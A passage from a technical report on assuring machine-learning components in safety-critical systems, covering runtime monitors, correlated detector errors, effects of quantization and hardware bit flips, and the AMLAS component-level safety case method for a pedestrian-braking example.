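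For missed people, m is 100 per cent with a monitor like SMIRK's anomaly detector, which checks only boxes already drawn.

The fallback can fail too. If it fails in a share f of the cases in which the monitor correctly calls it, the formula becomes:

r = e × (m + (1 − m) × f)

If f is 2 per cent, the optimistic result rises from 5 to 6.9 in 100,000, and the pessimistic one from 5 to 5.1 in 10,000. A better fallback therefore helps little until the monitor catches more of the real errors.

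### Why errors coincide

Models trained on the same pictures are affected by the same gaps and wrong labels, even if their designs are completely different. Using separate data and teams reduces the problem but does not remove it, because some people are harder than others for any camera-based model to detect. Suppose 1 per cent of encounters are hard, and the detectors' errors are independent within the hard group and within the rest. Each detector misses 5 per cent of people in hard encounters and about 0.05 per cent in the rest, which makes about 1 in 1,000 overall. This table compares several braking rules, using the same illustrative rate of 1 in 1,000 for false detections of harmless objects.

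| The car brakes if | Missed per million people, all errors independent | Missed per million people, 1% hard encounters | Needless braking per million harmless objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector reports a person | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two does | 1 | 25 | 2,000 |
| Both of two do | 2,000 | 1,975 | 1 |
| Two of three do | 3 | 73 | 3 |

Two detectors both miss 25 times as many people as multiplying their individual miss rates suggests, even though neither detector influences the other. The second detector is still valuable because it reduces the misses from 1,000 to 25 per million people, but it would be a mistake to claim a rate of one in a million.

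To test for independence, developers run both models on the same labelled encounters and count how often both are wrong. If each model misses 100 people in 100,000 encounters, independence predicts an average of 0.1 joint misses. Three or more joint misses would then occur in only about one in 6,500 such tests, so seeing three would be strong evidence of dependence. The developers can then repeat the count within each condition. If all the joint misses happen at night, the developers can add a sensor that does not need light or exclude night driving from the ODD.

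The same data can be used to measure the share of the central model's real errors that a monitor flags, which is the correct figure for a monitor. A good central model makes few errors, however. By the zero-failure formula, the monitor must catch 59 errors out of 59 to show that it misses less than 5 per cent. At one error per 1,000 encounters, collecting 59 errors takes about 59,000 encounters. Developers could gather errors faster from an earlier, weaker version of the detector, but they would have to show that the new version fails in similar ways.

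This count won't reveal that both models fail in a situation if the test pictures don't include it. Developers therefore also need an argument based on causes, which identifies the data, labels, sensors and assumptions the two models share and what would happen if each were wrong. Pairing the camera with a radar is better than adding a second camera network because the radar shares fewer causes of error with the camera.

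### When stopping is also dangerous

Needless alarms can make a car dangerous as well as useless. Rueß and Burton warn that wrongful emergency braking can cause severe harm. Adler and Klaes (2022) make the same point in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* about a machine that shuts down in the wrong situation.

The choice between monitors depends on how these harms compare. In an illustrative case, the detector misses one person over a given distance. If the monitor raises no alarm, that person has a 50 per cent chance of being injured. Full braking after a correct alarm always prevents the injury, but a needless full stop has a 1 per cent chance of injuring somebody.

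| Design | Missed people without an alarm | Needless interventions | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lenient monitor, full braking | 0.5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Sensitive monitor, full braking | 0.1 | 50 | 0.55 |
| Sensitive monitor, gentle slowing | 0.1 | 50 | 0.33 |

The last row assumes that gentle slowing prevents only half of the injuries after a correct alarm and causes an injury in 0.1 per cent of needless interventions. The sensitive monitor with full braking catches the most errors but leads to more injuries than no monitor. On an empty road, a needless stop might cause an injury only 0.1 per cent of the time. The total for this combination would then fall to 0.10, making it the best choice.

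The car could therefore adapt its response to the traffic behind it. Adler and Klaes describe the general trade-off in robots. A simple emergency stop is easy to assure but reduces performance because it ignores the situation. A robot that slows only when somebody is near, or steers around them, performs better. But it has to perceive its surroundings and predict what people will do, and engineers have to assure those abilities too. A fallback that avoids all needless stops may need the kind of AI it was supposed to replace.

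### Whether a monitor can lower the level of the model

If the monitor and fallback protect people, designers may ask to develop the central model less strictly. Existing standards allow this under certain conditions. ISO 26262 lets designers split a requirement rated D into two requirements rated B, assigned to two sufficiently independent elements that could each meet the original requirement alone. Designers can also assign the full D rating to a safety mechanism and develop the main function under ordinary quality management.

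SAE's ARP4754 guidelines have a similar rule for aircraft. If a catastrophe would require two independent parts to fail together, designers can develop one part to level A and the other to level C. The second part would then just fall within the level C limit in the draft of ED-324. Runtime assurance is similar because most of the evidence has to come from the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

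The case for lowering the level is strong when the safety mechanism can ensure safety without the model. If a radar could reliably stop the car for every person in its path, the camera would only make braking smoother or earlier, and its errors would matter much less. It would then be better to concentrate the effort on a small, verifiable part than to try to prove properties of a model with millions of weights.

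The objection is that a monitor for a learned model seldom meets these conditions, because it usually cannot do the job alone and may fail on the same inputs as the model. Developing the monitor's code to the strictest level shows that the code meets its specification, but not that the specification covers the model's errors. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* also warns that each redundant component may still need measures against systematic failures at the level originally assigned to the learned component.

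A lower assurance level also does not change how safe the whole system must be. The strictest level in IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, is SIL 4. According to Adler and Klaes, it allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, while common classifiers get between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong. To close the gap, a monitor would have to catch 90 to 99 per cent of the errors made by the best of these classifiers, and 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of those made by the worst. The comparison is rough, because safety standards apply these rates to random hardware faults and set no figure for how well measures against software faults must work.

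An assessor could reasonably accept a lower assurance level for the central model if given a measurement of the share of its real errors that the monitors catch, and evidence about common causes of failure in the model and its monitors. A low miss rate on test anomalies would not be enough.

### Hydrogen: AI outside the safety function

Flehmig and colleagues propose a design for transferring compressed hydrogen from shore to a ship in which safety does not depend on the AI. A leak in a closed space could explode, and hydrogen can burn once it makes up 4 per cent of the air. If the sensors detect that concentration, a conventional emergency shutdown automatically closes the valves and stops the pumps. This shutdown contains no AI and has to meet the required safety level on its own.

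The AI only gives the operators earlier warning. Seven small networks use readings from the first ten seconds of a leak to estimate how fast hydrogen is escaping, and a second model forecasts where the gas will go and how uncertain the forecast is. Hand-written rules check the sensor data for missing or frozen values, and a monitor flags unfamiliar inputs. If the forecast hydrogen concentration approaches 4 per cent, the system recommends measures such as more ventilation, which an operator has to start. The researchers therefore place the AI at usage level D, where it cannot affect the safety function.

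The researchers tested the models on 22 experiments and 10 simulations of hydrogen released into a 5.8-metre channel, not on a ship. With the whole chain running, the forecasts of hydrogen concentration were wrong by 2.5 percentage points on average, more than half of the 4 per cent limit. The data includes concentrations up to 31 per cent, so the errors near the limit may be smaller. When the researchers gave the model the true leak rate, its 95 per cent ranges contained 99 per cent of the measurements, but they were 12.8 percentage points wide on average. Warnings based on ranges this wide could lead operators to act too often or too late.

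The safety argument does not depend on these figures, because the automatic shutdown works without the forecast. The argument's weak point is the operators, who can also trigger the shutdown by hand. Adelard warns that AI that is not directly connected to a safety function can still affect safety through the people it advises. An operator who sees a reassuring forecast could delay a manual shutdown, although the automatic one would limit the consequences.

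Few other systems can copy this design. A simple sensor can measure hydrogen in the air, but no equally simple sensor can detect a person in the road.

### Nuclear sites: tolerate, supervise or trade off

Adelard's report for the ONR covers uses of AI for which no simple shutdown may exist. It describes three claims that a safety justification can make about an AI component:

- Any failure of the AI is tolerable because it cannot lead to a hazard.
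- The AI could cause a hazard, but other parts of the system or its operators prevent it.
- The AI adds some risk but prevents greater risks.

One system may need all three claims for different hazards. UK nuclear operators must also keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, so they have to show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative, even for a robot in a sealed room that can't hurt anyone. Adelard points out that harmlessness isn't enough because a random number generator might be equally harmless.

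Adelard considers automatic monitors on the AI's surroundings, its internal state and its behaviour, and finds limits in each. Controlling the surroundings can sometimes replace monitoring them, for instance by installing lamps so that a camera always has enough light. Adelard advises against relying heavily on detectors of unfamiliar inputs and against using a model's confidence values in reliability calculations. Behaviour monitors have to keep the system inside a region where it is both safe and effective. Tighter limits are easier to check but remove more of the benefit of using AI.

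Designs that check a result before anyone uses it are more promising. For example, an AI could propose a sequence of actions, and engineers could first test it on a simulation of the plant. The AI could then fail often without causing harm, as long as the simulation reveals the bad proposals.

When a monitor raises an alarm, Adelard expects that control will usually pass to a person, because a conventional system probably can't do the AI's task. It thinks the most realistic arrangement for nuclear use is for a person to mediate the AI's key decisions. This requires operators who have enough time and can do the task themselves. Too many false alarms can weaken this human fallback, because operators may start to ignore the system.

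### SAFEXPLAIN: patterns for different roles

SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, designed different architectures for different uses of AI. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, in the EU's CORDIS database of research results, describes three such uses. The AI can add safety-relevant information, intervene in how the system manages safety, or carry out the safety function itself. The architectures become more complex as the system relies more on the AI.

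The project also developed checks for three reasons to distrust an output. The input may differ from the training data, as when a system trained only on images of people receives an image of a dog. The model may be unreliable even on familiar inputs. The image may also contain too little information, for example when one object hides another.

insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a demonstrator with replaceable blocks for the AI, its supervision and its diagnostics. In this pattern the AI influences decisions but does not make them alone. The project applied it to a spacecraft docking with a satellite, and planned versions for assisted braking in cars and for railways. In the railway case, AIoDP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a more demanding role, in which learned software helps to carry out the safety function by detecting people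 on the track and near the doors.

The Italian company AIKO led the space case. A neural network estimated the satellite's position and orientation from camera pictures, while a separate safety module kept assessing whether docking was still feasible. In a live simulation, the team added sensor noise, delayed frames and disturbances to the model. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that the diagnostics detected all of them. This shows that the parts worked together, but the team chose the anomalies itself, so the result does not measure what share of the network's own errors the diagnostics would catch. An assessor needs that figure for the residual-risk calculation.

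The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which coordinated the project, also offers software that runs redundant, diverse copies of AI models. According to BSC's *Safexplain*, this makes a single hardware fault or a single wrong prediction less likely to cause a failure. Developers can test the protection against hardware faults by injecting a fault into one copy and checking whether the other still gives the right answer. To test the protection against wrong predictions, they have to count how often the diverse copies are wrong about the same picture.

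## Putting the component on real hardware

Developers train the pedestrian detector on a large computer, then alter it to run on a small one in the car. EASA therefore distinguishes the trained model, which comes out of the learning process, from the inference model, which runs in service, and requires applicants to verify both.

### From the trained model to the inference model

EASA divides the move from trained model to real hardware into three steps. In conversion, developers freeze the weights, remove the parts that only training needs, and often translate the model into another file format. In optimisation, they adapt its arithmetic to the target computer, for example by using fixed-point numbers. In the third step, they build the model into software or hardware, which includes compiling it. They then connect it to the sensors and the rest of the system.

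Even changing the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the compiler adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a large network performs billions of such operations, so small differences can accumulate.

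| Step | What can change | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Export to another format | An operation works differently or is missing | Run the same pictures through both versions and compare the outputs |
| Compression to fewer digits | Scores, individual decisions, or every detection | Repeat the full test and compare decisions one by one |
| Compilation | Order of arithmetic, mathematical libraries | Repeat the comparison on the car's own computer |
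| Execution on the accelerator | Running time, flipped bits | Measure the longest times and inject faults |
| Connection to camera and brakes | Order of colours, age of the picture, units | Test with the real camera and brakes attached |

Testing both the trained model and the inference model helps developers find the cause of a problem. If they tested only the inference model and it missed people, they could not tell whether the training data or the conversion caused the failure. Some tests are also easier to run on the trained model. Projected gradient descent, for instance, needs the gradients that conversion removes.

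Results for the trained model apply to the car only if the inference model behaves the same way. EASA asks applicants to set tolerances for the difference between the two models and show that no step in producing the inference model has harmed its required properties. Applicants then repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the inference model. If an optimisation changes the model's behaviour, they must return the model to the learning process and verify it there.

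A tolerance on the scores doesn't guarantee the same decisions. Suppose the scores may differ by up to 0.01 and the braking logic accepts boxes with a score of at least 0.50. If the score of a box around a person falls from 0.504 to 0.496, the change is within the tolerance, but the braking logic no longer accepts the box.

### How compression can remove every box

Training usually stores each number in 32 bits. Quantization to 8 bits compresses the numbers but leaves only 256 possible values, so developers choose a step size s and store each number x as the whole number nearest to x/s. To choose s, they run sample pictures through the network and see how large its values get, a process called calibration. If s is too small, large values fall outside the range and are cut off, and if s is too large, the rounding is coarse.

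*CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes a failure caused by steps that were far too coarse. A detector that measures cucumbers outputs box coordinates from 0 to 640 and confidence scores from 0 to 1 in a single table. The whole table shared one step size, so even a confidence of 0.85 was only 0.11 of a step and rounded to zero. The compressed detector was 2.4 times as fast as the original but found nothing in any picture. Leaving the last part of the network in 32 bits restored the detections but cut the speed to 1.4 times the original.

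*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for a different detector. After compression, the detector still output coordinates at all 8,400 positions in the picture, but every class score was zero. In the braking car, this fault would produce an empty list of boxes, which the braking logic would treat as an empty road. Testing the compressed detector on one labelled picture of a pedestrian would reveal the fault before release.

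Partial losses are harder to notice:

- In *Moving Like a Human* (2026), a person detector for small aircraft scored an average precision of 0.702 before compression and 0.694 after careful calibration. With the software library's default calibration, the same weights scored 0.361.
- *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) found that the precision of a large road-user detector fell from 0.718 to 0.546, so almost half of its boxes were false. A smaller network, trained to imitate the large one, kept a precision of 0.748 after compression.
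- A satellite's ship detector, in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026), gave lower scores to three quarters of the ships that both versions found. It therefore found fewer ships at every threshold, although lowering the threshold largely made up for this.

The satellite result also affects the uncertainty module. If developers calibrated it on the trained model's scores, a given score from the inference model will no longer correspond to the same probability, so they need to recalibrate it on the inference model.

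Compression can also change a network's robustness. *CrowdCC* (2026) tested crowd-counting networks on clean and corrupted pictures. Compression to 16 bits changed the loss caused by corruption by a median of 0.04 percentage points, and compression to 8 bits changed it by 1.91. At 8 bits, the loss shrank in 60 of 104 comparisons and grew in 44. Developers therefore can't predict whether compression will make their own detector more or less robust, and they have to repeat the fog and blur tests.

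### Same accuracy, different decisions

A compressed model can keep nearly the same average accuracy and still change some of its answers. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) compressed a visual question-answering model to 4 bits. Of its 9,000 answers, 265 (about 3 per cent) changed, but accuracy barely did, because roughly as many answers became wrong as became right.

Researchers call these changes flips. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a study of language models in which compression did the most harm on inputs where the original model was already unsure. For the pedestrian detector, those cases would probably include distant children and people in shadow.

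Suppose, for illustration, that the trained detector and the compressed one each miss 100 people in 100,000 encounters, but 40 of the people the compressed detector misses are ones the trained detector found. Both detectors meet the same limit on miss rate. But the anomaly detector's catch rate was measured on the trained detector's errors, so it no longer describes the compressed model in the car. The 40 new misses might also all happen at night, so developers should compare the two detectors' results on the same encounters, separately for each condition.

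They can find flips without labels by running both versions on the same recordings. Suppose the trained detector finds a person in 300,000 independent encounters, and the inference model also finds that person in each one. By the zero-failure formula, compression adds at most 1 miss in 100,000 at 95 per cent confidence. If the trained detector has a proven limit of 1 miss in 10,000, the inference model's limit is 1.1 in 10,000, at a combined confidence of at least 90 per cent.

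Some flips have other causes. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites a study in which changing the software that runs a model, restarting it or grouping its inputs differently also altered decisions. Developers should therefore first run the same version twice and count the differences, then freeze the software version along with the weights.

### Timing

A detector can output a correct bounding box too late. Suppose, for illustration, that each pedestrian detector takes 25 milliseconds per image. An ensemble of five running one after another takes 125 milliseconds, 100 more than a single detector. A car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 metres in those extra 100 milliseconds.

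At this speed, the braking rule leaves the car only 1.8 metres to spare, and the ensemble uses all but about 15 centimetres of that.

The computer also can't keep up with the camera, which delivers a picture every 100 milliseconds. If it queued the pictures, after ten seconds it would be analysing one that was two seconds old. To keep up, it would have to skip every fifth picture or run the networks in parallel.

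The average running time is a poor guide to the worst case. If a detector takes 25 milliseconds for each of 999 pictures and 150 for the next, its average is still about 25. But at ten pictures a second, it misses its 100-millisecond deadline once every 100 seconds. EASA therefore lists latency and worst-case execution time among the requirements that applicants should write for the inference model. Developers should measure the whole path from the camera to the brake command while every other program is running, and count a late detection as a miss.

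Compression does not always save time. In *CrowdCC*, the 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit one in 17 of 104 measurements, partly because some networks needed frequent conversions between number formats.

### Flipped bits

Hardware can also alter a correct inference model while it runs. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, explain that neutrons from cosmic rays and particles from radioactive impurities can flip a bit in a chip. They cite an estimate that a network with more than 10 million parameters has a 10 per cent chance of at least one flip in a month. Another rate they cite implies about one flip a month for a network with 10 million 32-bit parameters, so such estimates are uncertain by a factor of about ten.

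Most bit flips do little harm, but one in the wrong place can cause an enormous error. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, give an example in which flipping the highest exponent bit of a floating-point number changed it from 0.2 to about 6.8 × 10³⁷. A flip in an 8-bit whole number cannot change it by that much. Consistent with this, *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) found that floating-point networks fell to random accuracy when about 1 bit in 100,000 was wrong, while networks with single-bit weights remained usable up to about 1 in 1,000. Compression can therefore protect against random flips, but it does not protect against deliberate ones. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an attack that disabled an 8-bit image classifier by flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million.

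Researchers measure the effect of flips by injecting them and comparing the output with that of a fault-free run. Trying every possibility is rarely practical. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) needed 9.4 million injections to cover every possibility for the intermediate values of one small image classifier. By sampling more heavily where the effect was common or hard to predict, they used about 35,000 injections to estimate the failure rates to within 1 percentage point at 99 per cent confidence.

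Chai and colleagues injected flips into the instructions of a graphics processor running six language models. A single flip caused a crash or a wrong output in 21.7 per cent of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6 per cent. Eight independent flips would do so in about 86 per cent, so the flips don't seem to make each other much worse. Most failures were crashes. In a separate set of what appear to be 18,000 single-flip runs, 200 (about 1 per cent) finished normally with a wrong output. These silent errors are more dangerous for the braking car, because a crash at least triggers the braking logic's fallback. The shares may differ for vision networks, which use different operations.

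*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in a graphics processor for data centres. It reports about 25,000 silent errors and 28,000 crashes or other detected failures, so almost half of the faults that had an effect were silent. About half of the corrupted values were zero, and only 1 per cent were infinite or not valid numbers, so a simple check for invalid numbers would miss nearly all of the corruption. Fewer than 40 per cent of the other corrupted values had just one flipped bit, so tests that flip single bits do not represent this kind of damage well.

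### Wrong answers from a running computer

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put a small computer running an image classifier in a proton beam. The computer stopped working properly seven times, and recovery ranged from restarting a program to switching the power off and on. Twice, it kept running but gave wrong answers.

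In the longer of these two events, the classifier named 61 pictures correctly and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the pictures showed a bird. The answers arrived at the usual speed, and the system log, power readings and memory test all looked normal, though the test covered only 0.5 per cent of the memory. The wrong answers stopped when the researchers reloaded the accelerator as scheduled, so nobody knows how long they would have continued. The beam was far stronger than natural radiation at ground level, so the experiment shows what such a failure can look like but not how often drivers would face one.

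A watchdog, which only checks that a program is still running, would not have caught this. Memon and colleagues recommend checking the content of the output as well. After each camera picture, the braking car could run the detector on a stored picture of a pedestrian and check that it draws the right box. This would take 25 of every 100 milliseconds and reveal a lasting fault within about a tenth of a second, provided the fault affected the result for that picture. A checksum, a number calculated from all the weights, would reveal changes in the stored weights but not errors in the arithmetic.

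Another method, *PEEK* (2026), checks a large processor core by repeating its work on smaller ones. In simulations, the checker detected more than 65 per cent of injected faults, about 30 per cent had no effect, and fewer than 2 per cent caused a crash before they were detected. Detection usually took less than 4 microseconds, while the strictest automotive safety level allows milliseconds. The design protects an ordinary processor, so a car with a separate AI accelerator would need other protection for that chip.

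### When the monitor shares the hardware

An anomaly detector helps only if it keeps working when a fault disables the pedestrian detector. Tung and colleagues found that defects in a graphics processor's control circuits often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of the output of one of its processing units. If both models run on that unit, one defect could set both outputs to zero. The pedestrian detector would then draw no boxes, and an autoencoder would report a reconstruction error of zero, which would indicate a perfectly normal picture. Designers can avoid this by making the monitor send a changing code, so that a string of zeros counts as a failure.

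Shared memory and a shared camera create similar problems. If the camera freezes on a picture of an empty road, both models receive an ordinary picture, so neither is likely to raise an alarm. A time stamp on each picture would reveal the fault, and a radar would still detect a person on the road. The anomaly detector may notice dirt on the lens, but developers have to test this. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) used a generative model to turn robot camera recordings into 350,751 pictures with faults such as camera failure, blur and lens distortion. Developers could run both models on similar pictures and count how often both fail together, as they do when testing for statistical dependence between models.

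To demonstrate separation, engineers can combine analysis with tests:

1. They list everything the two models share, including the chip, memory, power supply, clock, camera and software libraries.
2. For each shared part, they either separate it or identify a check that detects its failure.
3. They inject faults into one model's hardware and check the other's output.
4. They run one model at its heaviest load and measure whether the other still meets its deadline.

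If engineers inject 3,000 independent faults into one model's hardware and none affects the other model, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of such faults would. This limit applies only to the kinds of fault they injected, and the graphics processor study shows that injecting only single bit flips is not enough.

### Which standards take over

Once the weights are fixed, much of the remaining work is conventional. EASA expects applicants to use its existing guidance in AMC 20-115D for software, AMC 20-152A for electronic hardware and AMC 20-193 for multi-core processors. EASA recognises DO-178C in the first of these and DO-254 in the second. For cars, ISO 26262 covers faults in the computer and requires engineers to analyse failures that could affect several parts at once.

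The main gap in existing guidance concerns graphics processors and other AI accelerators. EASA says the guidance doesn't account for their complex interference or unpredictable scheduling of operations, and that they will need guidance of their own. Interference could delay the detector when another program uses the same memory, even if every circuit works as designed.

In the simpler approach of the draft ED-324, from SAE International and EUROCAE, sensors, graphics processors and memory are "treated as random hardware". This fits flipped bits and worn-out parts, but not interference, which comes from the chip's design. When the ML constituent is only part of an item, learned and ordinary code may also share a processor and interfere with each other.

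### The space sector's handbook

Spacecraft face more radiation than cars, and nobody can replace a damaged chip in orbit. The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry write common standards through ECSS, which published its *Machine learning handbook* in 2024. The handbook offers guidelines for all European space programmes, except for software in category A, the most critical. It states that ECSS's software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms, not learned systems. Space agencies also had no finished standard for qualifying AI, so each project had to define its own.

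The handbook treats testing after post-training optimisation as a separate topic, so a project that follows it should test the model again after compression. It also covers unsupervised learning, which the first issue of ED-324 leaves out. A spacecraft team could therefore use it for an anomaly detector trained on unlabelled images.

For system design, it mainly proposes a safety cage, an architecture in which other processes run in parallel with the learned function and keep the system away from catastrophic states. Warning states let the system react earlier. For a spacecraft approaching a satellite, a warning state might be a closing speed slightly above the plan, and a catastrophic state would be a collision. Like any checker, the cage needs its own measurements, and preferably its own computer. If it shared a board with the learned function, a single radiation particle could disable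 both.

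## Why some certification methods stop at the component boundary

Once the pedestrian detector works on the car's own computer, its developers can put their evidence together in a safety case, and they have to decide how much of the car that case covers. Some methods, such as the well-documented AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) from the University of York, cover only the AI component. Developers who use AMLAS start from the safety requirements of the whole system and finish with an argument that the component meets the ones assigned to it, but they do not have to show that those requirements are right.

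### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides its method into six stages. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a template for one part of the safety argument. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim in a diagram to the evidence, assumptions and context behind it. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

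| Stage | What the developers do | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out which safety requirements fall on the component | Find every person in the car's lane by 21 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements on performance and robustness | Miss at most 1 person in 10,000, including in rain and at dusk |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and validate the data for development, internal testing and verification | Collect pictures of people at every distance up to 40 metres |
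| 4. Learning | Train several models, record each decision and choose one | Choose the version with the best balance of misses and false boxes |
| 5. Verification | Have independent people test the model on new data, with formal proofs where possible | Test on half-hidden people in fog |
| 6. Deployment | Check the assumptions about hardware and inputs, test the integrated component and plan its monitoring | Repeat the tests after compression to 8 bits |

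Stage 1 sets the component boundary. Developers use the system's safety requirements and descriptions of the operating environment, the system and the component to write component requirements that do not yet mention machine learning. The argument's main claim is that the component meets these requirements in the stated environment, on the assumption that the system's engineers have identified the right requirements for it. Hawkins and colleagues expect the evidence for this assumption to appear in the safety case for the whole system.

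Stage 2 extends slightly beyond the component boundary, because developers have to validate the new requirements against the old ones. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. Experts can review the requirements, or developers can simulate a system whose component meets them in a set of scenarios.

Developers can return to an earlier stage at any time. If they find during verification that the detector fails in certain conditions, they may have to change the robustness requirements and collect more data.

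The method excludes system-level testing, but stage 6 includes monitoring after release. Engineers compare the component's performance with its requirements and look for changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, the team discovered that the system could detect a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard at the design stage, so the team had to re-evaluate the original hazard analysis.

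### Where developers have applied it

The AI Clinician recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The team that applied AMLAS to it found stages 1 and 2 particularly difficult. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model's output could lead to them. A wildfire alert system has also been through all six stages, and its argument is organised around two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. SMIRK, a simulated braking system, also has an AMLAS safety case.

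According to Paterson and colleagues, the method has also supported guidance from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the English National Health Service, as well as ISO/PAS 8800 for cars. AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and reward.

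UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026), the summary of a conference talk by a Thales safety engineer, describes a project that supplements AMLAS with two techniques for finding hazards, one of them SOTIF. In this framework, assurance becomes stricter as people supervise the system less closely.

These cases show that engineers can build the argument in very different fields, but they are weak evidence that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well the method works and how it fits into a wider safety case. A complete argument can also contain a mistake, such as the wrong limit for repeated misses in SMIRK's safety case.

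### Four reasons to stop there

Established standards already govern the levels around the component. In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues warn developers not to use the method in isolation, and list ARP4754A for aircraft and ISO 21448 for cars among the documents to use with it. If AMLAS had its own rules for brakes, a carmaker would have two sets of rules for the same part. But engineers wrote many of the older standards with conventional parts in mind, so a brake engineer who receives a detector's list of bounding boxes may not think to ask whether its misses come in clusters.

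Suppliers also deliver parts without knowing the final product. ISO 26262 allows for this with the safety element out of context, a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. The process has four steps:

1. The supplier assumes what a future car will require of the part and how the car will use it.
2. It develops and tests the part against these assumed requirements.
3. It delivers the part with the assumptions in writing.
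4. The carmaker compares the assumptions with its own car. If they differ, somebody has to change the part or the car, or show that the difference does not matter.

Writing down a component's surroundings works well for a microcontroller, because a few figures such as voltage and temperature describe most of them. A pedestrian detector's surroundings include everything that can appear in front of a camera, so no supplier can list them all.

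A third advantage of a bounded object is that engineers can test it with recorded data. The carmaker can record its 30,000 test encounters once and replay them to each new version of the detector. Replaying them to the whole car would not work, because once the car brakes, the recorded pictures no longer match what its camera would capture. Testing the whole car would require new drives or a simulator for each version. If a car met a person in its lane once every 1,000 kilometres (an illustrative figure), 30,000 encounters would take 30 million kilometres of driving.

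Finally, a boundary lets companies assign responsibility. If the detector misses more people than its supplier promised, the supplier has to improve it. If the detector performs as promised and the car still hits people, the carmaker has to find out why. But an accident can happen even when both companies have fulfilled their contract, and each can then blame the other.

All four reasons explain why a component-level argument is practical. They do not show that a car built from assured parts is safe.

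### A detector that meets its specification in an unsafe car

The main objection to stopping at the component is that safety is a property of the whole system. Paterson and colleagues at York agree, calling this a fundamental principle and criticising a tendency to ask whether the technology is safe instead of whether the system containing it is safe. In the three illustrative cases below, the pedestrian detector passes every test in its specification.

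In the first case, the requirement is wrong. The vehicle team calculated that the car could stop from 50 km/h if it began braking 21 metres from a person. The calculation assumed a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is realistic on a dry road, but the car's ODD includes heavy rain. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 27 metres to stop and hits the person at about 25 km/h, even though the detector drew a correct box in every frame.

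Braking two seconds before a collision instead of 1.5 would give the car 28 metres, just enough to stop. The engineers would then also have to test the detector at 28 metres, where a child one metre tall is only 36 pixels high, compared with 48 at 21 metres. A mistake about the road surface therefore changes what the neural network has to detect.

Now suppose that the requirement is right but the camera moves. The braking logic calculates the distance to a person from the number of pixels between the horizon and their feet. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.3 metres above the road, the distance in metres is 1,300 divided by that number. On a new model, the designers lower the camera to the grille, one metre above the road, and nobody updates the formula. The feet of a person 20 metres away are now 50 pixels below the horizon, so the car calculates a distance of 26 metres.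 It starts braking when the person is 16 metres away, about half a metre too late to stop, and hits them at about 10 km/h, even though every box was in the right place in the picture.

In the last case, the driver misreads a warning. Heavy snow takes the car outside its ODD, so a monitor correctly switches off automatic braking and an amber icon lights up on the dashboard. The safety case assumes that 95 per cent of drivers understand the icon. If 30 per cent think it means pedestrian detection is on, six times as many drivers as expected are relying on automatic braking when it is off.

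The AMLAS guidance cites models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. Their results depend heavily on each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. A hospital could therefore make its model less reliable by changing its admissions policy, without altering the software.

### Checking the assumptions at integration

One reply to the objection is to write the assumptions down and check them when the component goes into the car. Engineers can do this with an assume-guarantee contract, which pairs an assumption A about the component's surroundings with a guarantee G about its behaviour. The work is divided as follows:

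- The supplier shows that G holds whenever A does.
- The carmaker shows that its car satisfies A.
- The carmaker also shows that G, together with the guarantees of the other parts, is enough to meet the requirement on the whole car.

If all three hold, the carmaker can rely on the supplier's tests without repeating them. How much this helps depends on whether the carmaker can check A. These are illustrative assumptions behind the pedestrian detector:

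| Assumption | How the carmaker can check it | Can it settle the matter before release? |
|---|---|---|
| The camera is 1.25 to 1.35 metres above the road | Measure the height | Yes |
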